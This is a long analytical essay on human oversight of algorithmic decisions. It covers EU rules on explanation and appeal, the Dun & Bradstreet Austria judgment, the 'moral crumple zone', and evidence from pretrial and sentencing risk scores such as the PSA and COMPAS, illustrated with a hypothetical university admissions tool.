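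These experiments suggest how review could get worse as models improve, although nobody in them was overseeing a system and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. An officer who reads a long, fluent case for rejecting an applicant may find it equally convincing whether or not the transcript supports it, in which case c would fall. Most of the effect on opinions faded within five to ten months, but an officer decides within minutes. The university could keep explanations short and link each claim to the line in the file that supports it, so the officer checks a grade instead of weighing an argument.

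### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require oversight to be "meaningful". Green argues that there is no good evidence for any of these approaches, and that they do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable.

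Green argues that an agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making the original prediction. The agency also wants both the consistency of fixed rules and the flexibility of human discretion, without deciding which should prevail. Green thinks officials should improve an algorithm or stop using it if they don't trust it without frequent overrides.

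Human review can also affect who gets blamed for an algorithm's mistakes. Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that informs what help job seekers get, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion". In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the officers who used the match, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

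Human review could not realistically have made that system safe. Out of 100 matches, 96 would be false. A detective who rejected 90% of the false matches and kept every true one would still be left with about ten false matches and four true ones. The people who chose the system had far more influence over the number of wrongful arrests than the detective did.

Green instead proposes institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, an agency must justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. It must show that the use doesn't cross a red line, such as violating fundamental rights, that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the stakes, and that evidence supports any human oversight it proposes. The algorithm's role should be smaller when the decision needs more discretion or the algorithm is less trustworthy, ranging from largely making the decision to having no part in it.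 Second, the agency publishes its justification, and it can't use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it.

One reply is that the evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. In an evaluation Green cites, staff using a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. The Parliament Magazine gives another example, drivers who take over when an autonomous car gets into danger. These reviewers may succeed because they have information the system lacks, such as a family's history or an obstacle in the road. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis also suggests that many experiments gave people little chance to learn the job. This evidence weakens the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but an agency still has to find out whether its own staff can oversee the one it uses.

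A policy brief from ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, recommends that the AI Act require tests of whether human oversight works, and that nobody rely on oversight that fails them. This proposal keeps the most useful part of Green's first stage without requiring a public vote on every system. Article 14 of the final Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

Green's deeper objection is that some systems would be unjust even with perfect reviewers, a problem that testing doesn't resolve. Accurate facial recognition could still enable mass surveillance, and good oversight would make the technology harder to oppose. The AI Act partly addresses this objection by banning some practices. Green's public approval stage would cover more uses, but it would be slow, and a majority might approve a system that mostly harms a minority.

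The EU's own data protection authority now accepts much of the critique, warning that adding a person doesn't inherently ensure better outcomes and shouldn't serve to deflect accountability for a system's decisions (EDPS, 2025). According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), research by Sele and Chugunova found that keeping a human in the loop made people more willing to use AI but potentially reduced accuracy.

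If the university had to justify its officers' review under Green's first stage, whether 200 practice files were enough would depend on the system's accuracy. Catching ten of 20 planted mistakes is consistent with a true catch rate of about 27% to 73%, and wrongly changing nine of the other 180 decisions is consistent with a true rate of wrong changes of about 2.3% to 9%. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the university couldn't tell whether its officers make decisions better or worse. With one that is right 98% of the time, it could be fairly sure that they make decisions worse, because even at 2.3% they would spoil more correct decisions than the system got wrong.

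## Explanation, appeal and responsibility

If admissions officers catch only half of a system's mistakes, applicants have to find the rest. They are sometimes the best people to do this, because they know, for example, that their physics grade was an 8 and not a 3. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed, and it requires all five of the following steps. The university has to tell applicants that a machine scored them, explain the result, give them a way to challenge it, have a person look at the case afresh, and provide a remedy if they turn out to be right.

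### How applicants drop out along the way

Each step helps only the people who got through the one before. Suppose the university has wrongly rejected 100 applicants. Of these, 90% read the notice about the software, 30% of those ask for an explanation, and half of those who receive one find grounds to appeal. The reviewer upholds 60% of their appeals, and the university still has places for 80% of the people who win. About six of the 100 get in (100 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8).

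A reviewer who never made a mistake would raise that number only to about 11. Sending every rejected applicant an explanation, without waiting for a request, would raise it to about 22 if the additional recipients appealed as often as the others. The percentages are hypothetical, but they show how a university could spend heavily on its appeal panel and still help few people. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, recommends that organisations send explanations proactively and that any organisation refusing to explain a decision give its reasons within a short, fixed time.

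Notifying people takes much less work. Article 26 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers of the listed high-risk systems to tell people that the system is being used on them, even if it only assists a human decision. The article doesn't specify when or how prominently deployers must do this. A sentence in the application form's terms might comply, but an applicant is far more likely to act on one in the rejection letter.

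### The €10 phone contract

The leading European judgment on explanations, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), arose after a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month. It refused her because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment, and the agency replied that the logic was a trade secret.

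An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019. The agency gave her no further information, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good, the opposite of the result that had lost her the contract.

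The Court of Justice held that the GDPR's right of access gives people in CK's position a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively use their right to contest an automated decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, so the explanation has to be good enough for them to challenge the decision.

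An organisation therefore has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. It has to do this even if the system is complex. Sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this requirement. The court added that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

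An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted much more, including the formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of the scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK could have used that list to check whether the explanation was true. The Court of Justice gave her a right to an explanation she could understand, but left much of the checking to regulators and courts. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests in each case. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access when trade secrets were at stake.

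This prevents blanket refusals, but someone who suspects that an explanation is false may need legal proceedings to find out. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg ruled in CK's favour more than five years after CK first won in court, and the case still had to return to the court in Vienna.

### Three explanations of one rejection

An account of how a system works, the reasons for one result, and a statement of what would have changed that result are different things. Suppose the admissions tool uses this formula, with grades out of 10 and the other marks out of 100:

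score = 6 × average grade + 0.2 × essay mark + 0.2 × reference mark

The software misreads an applicant's physics grade as a 3 instead of an 8, which lowers the average of their five grades from 7.4 to 6.4. With 50 for the essay and 60 for the references, the applicant scores 38.4 + 10 + 12 = 60.4, below the cut-off of 63. With the right physics grade, the applicant would have scored 66.4 and an officer would have read the application in full.

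| Explanation | What the university could write | What the applicant still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works | Grades count for up to 60 points, the essay for 20 and references for 20. This year's cut-off was 63. | Why their own score was too low |
| Reasons for this result | You received 38.4 points for grades, 10 for the essay and 12 for references. We recorded your physics grade as 3. | What would have been enough |
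| What would have changed it | With a 6 in physics, or 63 for the essay, you would have reached the cut-off. | Whether the recorded data are correct |

The reasons reveal the misread grade at once. A statement of what would have changed the result might not, because the university can choose which change to mention. If the university said only that a better essay would have changed the result, the statement would be true, but the applicant might spend a year practising essays when a scanning error had caused the rejection. The Court of Justice treats the accuracy of the data as a separate matter, covered by the right to see the data. An applicant who suspects a mistake should request both the data and the explanation.

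A general account of the system is the least useful of the three for correcting an individual score, but it lets people object to the scoring rule. Applicants, schools or journalists could ask why grades count three times as much as the essay.

A machine-learning model with millions of parameters can't be reduced to such a simple sum, so other software has to estimate how much each item mattered. The judgment requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", which ought to exclude a chatbot's fluent account, written afterwards, if it doesn't match how the score was calculated.

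### When an officer made the decision

The right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerns decisions made solely by automated means. If an officer looked at a score and then rejected an applicant, the applicant would rely on the AI Act instead. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that used the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The person must consider that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

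The explanation given to the rejected applicant should therefore cover the human part of the decision as well. The software ranked the application 5,400th and proposed a rejection, and an officer spent five minutes on the file and agreed because the references were weak. The one-sentence reason that officers write for each file would be very useful for this. If thousands of those sentences read "agree with score", they would be evidence that nobody had really decided, and under the SCHUFA ruling the applicants might then have the GDPR's stronger rights after all.

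Article 86 does not give people a right to a new decision. The next step under the Act is to complain to the market surveillance authority, which enforces it. BEUC wants explanations to be detailed enough for people to recognise breaches, such as biased data or ineffective oversight, before they complain. But an applicant can discover a misread grade from a single letter, not a bias against a whole group.

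The starting dates weaken these rights further. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties in Article 26 to December 2027 but didn't mention Article 86, which formally took effect in August 2026. However, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, includes a general exemption for high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public university that buys its scoring tool in 2026 may have until 2030, and a private one that never changes its tool may escape these duties altogether. Data protection law applies to both in the meantime.

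### Who appeals, and what they win

Some researchers want developers to build in ways to challenge decisions from the start, which they call contestability by design. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) draws five features from earlier research: built-in safeguards, controls that let people influence a decision, explanations, a way to request human intervention, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. Adding these later can be impossible. For example, if the software never stored the grades it extracted, nobody can show the applicant that it misread the 8.

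Even where people can appeal, perhaps few do. KFF, a US health policy organisation, found that in 2023 patients and doctors appealed about 12% of private Medicare insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance. The insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the refusals that were appealed. These figures include refusals made with and without AI. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 82% figure can't be applied to all refusals, but many of the patients who never appealed may also have had good cases.

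A successful appeal may also help only the person who made it. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2022 the board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that a partly automated system had removed. It found that 215 users had appealed against removals of the same cartoon and 98% had won, but Meta had left the image in the database that triggered the removals until the case reached the board.

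*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes four remedies from research on public services: putting the error right, punishing those responsible, paying compensation, and guaranteeing that the failure won't happen again. The Colombian users had the error put right but got no guarantee that it wouldn't happen again. If the university's panel finds a misread transcript, it should admit the applicant if the corrected file justifies a place, and then have someone recheck every transcript in the same format.

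The reviewer on appeal should read the file without seeing the score or the first officer's reasons, or the second review may just repeat the first. If 400 people appeal and each full reading takes 15 minutes, the readings will take 100 hours. The university also needs places for applicants who win their appeals, so it could hold back 40 of its 2,000 places until the appeals are over. This would delay offers to 40 other applicants, which seems justified because it allows an appeal to change the result.

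### The moral crumple zone

When nobody corrects an automated system's mistake in time, the blame often falls on the nearest human, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Automation normally flew the plane at that altitude, so the pilots had had little practice flying it by hand, yet it was easy to call the crash pilot error.

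An admissions officer with two minutes per file didn't choose the software, set the workload or fix the cut-off, but their name is on the rejection. They would still deserve some blame if they had the original transcript on the screen and ignored an obvious misreading by the software. If they saw only the score, the people who designed the screen should answer for the mistake instead.

The AI Act places oversight duties on the provider and the deployer, which is better than how blame is usually assigned. Articles 14 and 26 require them to enable and support the person overseeing the system, but place no separate duties on that person.

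However, under the amended Article 25 in Osborne Clarke's copy, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. In the triage case, the hospital's engineers altered the software without supervision. If their changes were substantial, the hospital would take on the provider's duties for its version, and the original company would no longer have them. The company would still have to cooperate, for example by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and the Digital Omnibus added fines for failing to cooperate.

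An exception applies to companies that have clearly ruled out turning their system into a high-risk one. A university that used such a company's chatbot to rank applicants could have all of a provider's duties but little of the information needed to fulfil them. This may deter universities from using chatbots this way, but it doesn't help applicants whom a chatbot has already ranked.

Laux argues that developers should have some oversight duties when a system keeps changing and its users can't oversee it effectively alone. Developers already make judgements that affect individual results. For example, whoever sets the fraud score at which a bank's software blocks a card payment decides in advance which payments will fail.

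### Checking the overseers

Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must assess a listed high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Recital 96* includes education among these services. Under Article 27, the assessment describes how and how often the organisation will use the system, whom it may affect and harm, how human oversight will work, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The organisation then sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

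This is a good time for the university to decide who hears appeals and how many places to hold back. But Article 27 requires it only to describe the oversight, so it could accurately report two-minute reviews without testing whether they catch anything. In similar cases it could also rely on an assessment by the provider, which has an interest in a favourable result. Article 77, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, provides a useful check. It allows national bodies that protect fundamental rights to obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work, so an equality body could investigate a pattern that no single applicant would notice.

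Logs record what happened when the university used the plan on real applications. To reconstruct a rejection, the university needs the extracted grades, the score, the software version, the officer's provisional view, the final decision and the reason for it. The Act requires deployers to keep logs only when those logs are under their control. If the software runs on the provider's servers, the university's contract should give it access to the logs.

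The override rate, the share of results that officers change, can't show auditors whether oversight works, because it counts good and bad changes together. The two officers who each changed 95 results had the same rate, although one improved accuracy and the other reduced it.

A minimum override rate would be a harmful target, because officers could meet it by changing borderline files at random. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, since it may follow a software update or a week of staff shortages. To check whether the officers are helping, experienced readers could judge 50 files where the officer accepted the result and 50 where the officer changed it, without seeing the score or the officer's decision. This would take 25 hours. The accepted files are included because any errors the officers missed would be among them.

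Laux offers a broader plan, based on an idea from democratic theory. Democracies earn trust partly by planning for officials who fail or abuse their power, through elections, courts and separate branches of government. Laux wants organisations to apply the same institutional distrust to human overseers, who may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. The plan covers both people who influence a decision before it is final, such as admissions officers, and people who correct it afterwards, such as auditors and appeal panels.

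Laux proposes six principles: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, enforceable accountability, and transparency. Justification would mean showing that the officers catch errors, and transparency would mean publishing the test results in a form applicants can understand. Limited powers would keep the head of admissions off the appeal panel. Enforceable accountability would let applicants appeal or go to court when oversight fails.

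The other two principles have drawbacks. Replacing auditors regularly makes them less likely to be lenient with a provider to win the next contract, but each new auditor has to learn the system. Groups can cancel out their members' biases, but they can also amplify them. Laux also thinks two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgements, so the Act's two-person rule for biometric matches makes more sense as a protection against bad motives than as a way to improve accuracy.

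Laux wrote while legislators were still negotiating the Act, and the plan is theoretical and untested. Laux expects it to improve incentives more reliably than competence. It also needs an agreed measure of success, which is easier to find for injuries than for fairness. The university could still adopt its structure easily. A three-person appeal panel with one outside member and one seat changing each year would always have two people who know the system and one who has no past decisions to defend.

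## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

American courts have used risk scores long enough for researchers to study what happens when a person makes the final decision. A risk score is a prediction, given as a number or category, of how likely someone is to do something, such as miss a court date. Judges mostly see these scores soon after an arrest, when they decide whether to release someone before trial, and at sentencing. A wrong decision at either point can put someone in jail or prison, including people awaiting trial who have not been convicted.

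### From nine facts to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a free tool for decisions about release before trial, developed by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, from the initiative that helps courts adopt it. APPR's *How the PSA Works* describes how it gets from a criminal record to a judge's decision:

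1. Court staff look up nine facts about the person: their age, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, any earlier misdemeanour, felony or violent convictions, any court dates missed in the past two years, any missed before that, and any earlier sentence to incarceration.
2. Software gives points for these facts and produces three scores. Four factors predict whether the person will miss a court date, seven predict a new arrest, and five predict a new arrest for a violent offence. The first two scores run from 1 to 6, and the third is a flag that is either present or absent.
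3. A rule written by local officials matches the scores to a recommendation.
4. The judge considers the recommendation along with everything else in the case, and decides.

The points come from logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an outcome. Suppose 20% of people with no pending charge miss a court date, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a pending charge doubles the odds (an odds ratio of 2), they become 2 to 4, a probability of about 33%. According to Stanford Law School (2019), the PSA's developers rounded the odds ratios to make scoring easier and help the tool work in more places.

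The tool is unusually open. The point system is public, and APPR (2022) requires every report to list the person's nine factors and three scores. A defence lawyer who finds that a report wrongly lists a missed court date can therefore work out what the score should have been.

Officials have the most discretion in the third step. The PSA itself doesn't recommend release or detention, so two counties could give the same person the same scores and opposite recommendations. Someone who complains that "the algorithm" recommended bail for a defendant may be objecting to a cut-off that a local committee chose.

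Most of the tools in use are about this simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, found only one real-world example of advanced machine learning in criminal risk assessment, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They also cite a review in which six pretrial tools, including the PSA, scored from 0.64 to 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy. If one defendant went on to miss court, for example, and another didn't, a tool in this range would give the first a higher risk score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

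### What Eric Loomis could not see

COMPAS, a commercial tool from a company then called Northpointe, is much less open than the PSA. The best-known legal challenge to it is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors alleged that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent.

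The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS bar charts that showed a high risk of reoffending on all three scales. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge still cited the assessment as one reason for ruling out probation, and imposed sentences that included six years of confinement.

Loomis could read 21 questions and answers about his record, including one that listed 12 previous arrests. He couldn't find out how much each answer counted, because Northpointe treated the weighting as a trade secret. An expert witness for the defence said the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

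Loomis argued that this secrecy stopped him from checking whether the information behind his sentence was accurate, that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS wrongly took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he could check the answers and use other information to argue that the score was wrong, that a judge could weigh group data alongside other factors, and that including gender made the predictions more accurate.

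The first part of that reasoning is weak. Checking the answers would reveal a miscounted arrest but not a badly chosen weight. A defendant would also struggle to argue that other facts should lower a score without knowing which facts it already includes. If Loomis had pointed to a steady job, nobody in the courtroom could have said how much his COMPAS score already reflected it.

The court limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may consider them when diverting low-risk people from prison, assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the conditions of supervision. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score can't be the deciding factor in whether community supervision is safe. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to apply together, because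 a judge who decides that someone can't be supervised safely in the community has nearly decided on prison.

Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must now also carry five warnings:

- The company has used trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
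- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
- Its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The third warning refers partly to an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than black defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Part of the difficulty is that reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, but only 200 of 1,000 in another. A tool labels 500 people in the first group high risk, of whom 300 reoffend, and 200 in the second, of whom 120 reoffend.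 The label is equally reliable for both groups, because 60% of the people labelled high risk in each group reoffend. But among people who would not have reoffended, it wrongly labels 200 of 500 in the first group (40%) and only 80 of 800 in the second (10%). As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, when groups reoffend at different rates, a tool generally can't equalise both the label's reliability and the error rates, so somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more.

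Two judges agreed with the result in *Loomis* but wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted sentencing judges to record the tool's strengths and weaknesses in each case, and complained that the lawyers could not explain how it worked. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get", but it had refused a brief from Northpointe.

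The sentence survived largely because the trial judge said it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. That claim is hard to test, and the judge may not have known whether it was true, because someone who has seen three high bars on a chart can't easily tell what they would have thought without them. Researchers can, however, test whether scores change sentences across many cases by showing judges the score in some and withholding it in others.

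### The Dane County trial

Dane County, also in Wisconsin, ran the first real-world randomised trial of a risk score's effect on judges' decisions, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout only if the number was even. The printout gave the PSA scores, a recommendation and the person's age and criminal history. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record.

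The judge could release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or require cash bail, which the person has to deposit before being released. The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, but the published analyses use interim data from the first year and cover 1,891 people, counting only each person's first case.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the PSA-based recommendations:

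| | Score not shown (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Recommendation was cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Recommendation was a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| **Total agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

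The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw the score and 69.9% when the judge did not, a difference of only 5.6 percentage points. An inspector who saw only the first figure could overestimate how much the judge deferred to the machine. The judge required cash bail in 25.6% of cases with the score and 25.2% without it, so the score mainly affected which people had to pay, not how many.

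### Outcomes that nobody can observe

It is harder to tell whether the score made the decisions better. The court finds out whether a person comes back on a signature bond only if the judge chooses one, so nobody learns what a person required to post cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision-maker's choices determine which outcomes anyone can observe. The admissions office has the same problem with rejected applicants.

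The problem also affected the PSA. Its developers collected 1.5 million records but could use only about half, because in the others the person had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete (APPR). They therefore built a tool for everyone who is arrested using data only on people judges had released.

Randomisation gets around part of the problem. Imai and colleagues published the trial's early counts of missed court dates, which show how. Scaled up to 10,000 cases in each group, they work like this:

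1. Without the score, 2,312 people would get a signature bond and then miss a court date. With the score, 2,331 would. That is 19 more mistaken releases.
2. Without the score, 5,164 would get a signature bond and come to court. With it, 5,105 would. That is 59 fewer correct releases.
3. Because case numbers decided who was in which group, about the same number of people in each would have come to court on a signature bond. If 59 fewer of them got one, 59 more must have had to post cash bail unnecessarily.
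4. Altogether, the score adds 78 wrong decisions per 10,000, or less than one percentage point.

The method gives only the difference between the two groups in how many people had to post bail unnecessarily, not the number in either group. That difference is enough to show whether the score helped.

An effect this small could easily be due to chance. Using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's accuracy on missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They call their estimates relatively precise. However, a simple comparison of the early counts has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so those figures are consistent with a modest benefit or harm.

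The score also could not have improved accuracy much. If it only ever moved the judge towards the recommendation, it changed about one decision in 18, so accuracy would have risen by less than six percentage points even if every change had been correct.

The trial could have underestimated the score's influence, because the judge saw it in half the cases. A judge who learned from the even-numbered cases which facts the PSA counts could have started weighing them the same way in the odd-numbered ones. The researchers assumed that earlier cases didn't affect later ones, and they limited the analysis to each person's first case to make this more plausible. Randomising whole courts instead of single cases would be a stronger test but would need far more judges.

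Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the court had followed every recommendation. No group in the trial did this, so the researchers could calculate only a range of possible results. Even so, they found that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, especially for non-white arrestees.

This doesn't prove that the judge was better at predicting behaviour. The recommendation was cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in 25%. A stricter rule will usually impose bail on more people who would have returned to court anyway. A more lenient local rule, using the same scores, might have done much better.

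### Judges who overrule the score

A fairer test of prediction compares a judge and an algorithm that release the same number of people. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, made this comparison for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. If a judge released 70 out of 100 defendants, for example, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had instead released the 70 with the lowest risk scores. Some of those 70 had stayed in jail, so no one could observe how they would have behaved if released, which is the selective labels problem again. To address it, the researchers relied on the court assigning cases to judges almost at random. Some judges release many more people than others, so the defendants they release help show how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would behave.

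NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a research summary, reports that the judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. These overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with an algorithm releasing the same number of people. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance.

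The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. They had similar politics and experience to their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. These judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for apparently similar defendants, so a court couldn't have identified them from their override rates.

The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether the person could afford bail, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors, including race. The less accurate judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

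Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges what the best ones do and, if that fails, limiting the discretion of the least accurate. The first idea is attractive, but the research doesn't show that judges who copy these habits will improve. The second would be hard to do fairly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the number of judges in the study at 62, so the successful 10% are about six people. That is enough to show that good overrides are possible, but it is weak evidence for deciding which judges should keep their discretion.

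In an earlier simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and estimated that following it could cut crime (here mainly meaning missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount, real judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The judges were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones.

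These gains depend on the court following the model every time. A court that only shows judges a score should expect much smaller gains, since judges in both Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city rejected about half of the recommendations to be strict. The simulation also used a more complex model than the PSA, so Dane County's result doesn't refute the simulation's findings.

### Overrides that serve other values

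Accuracy is a reasonable test for bail decisions, where the law in the mid-Atlantic city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing has other purposes, including punishment and deterrence, so a judge can have a good reason to reject an accurate prediction.

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, partly to divert low-risk people from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), whose findings Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that judges often departed from it. A tentative simulation suggested that following it consistently would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, while slightly increasing reoffending. But the score counted youth as a risk, and *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resist such tools, points out that young people would have received longer sentences if judges had followed it. The leniency that spared them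 probably reduced accuracy, but many people think that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime.

The same discretion can let prejudice affect decisions. In Virginia, judges' departures from the score were associated with longer sentences for black defendants. In Kentucky, judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for similar white ones, so a tool meant to reform bail increased racial disparities in release, according to *Ghosting the Machine*. Auditing only the score would not have revealed this.

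### Do judges rely on the scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. In Virginia, the score's influence fell over time, whereas it would be expected to rise if judges had gradually stopped thinking for themselves. They also cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

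The conclusion is well supported for the average judge using these tools. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges would have made fewer mistakes by trusting the algorithm more. In laboratory experiments, people have relied on algorithms both too much and too little, but the bail research mainly suggests that judges rely on them too little.

A small average effect can hide a large one in borderline cases. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. That is a large effect for those defendants, even if most defendants would have received the same decision without a recommendation.

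Albright's explanation also differs from automation bias. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks for a decision. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, a recommendation to release partly protects the judge from criticism, while a recommendation to detain makes the decision look reckless. A judge might therefore follow a score without believing it, and training about automation bias would do little to prevent that.

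In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The algorithm was no more accurate before elections, so judges probably followed it more because ignoring it had become riskier for them.

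Courtrooms also have protections that many offices lack. A defence lawyer can argue against the score, the judge has other sources of information, and a higher court may review the reasons. An admissions officer with two minutes per file has none of these. Judges' independence therefore does not show that admissions officers, caseworkers or recruiters are equally hard to sway.

### What old tools can show about newer AI

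The court studies mostly tested short formulas applied to a few facts from a criminal record. A newer system could also read police reports, medical notes and hearing transcripts. Access to these sources might remove the main advantage of the most accurate judges, who did better by using information the algorithm didn't have. The system might also write a fluent argument for detention, which could sway a judge more than a score of 5 on a six-point scale. The finding that judges don't over-rely on the PSA is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat such a system.

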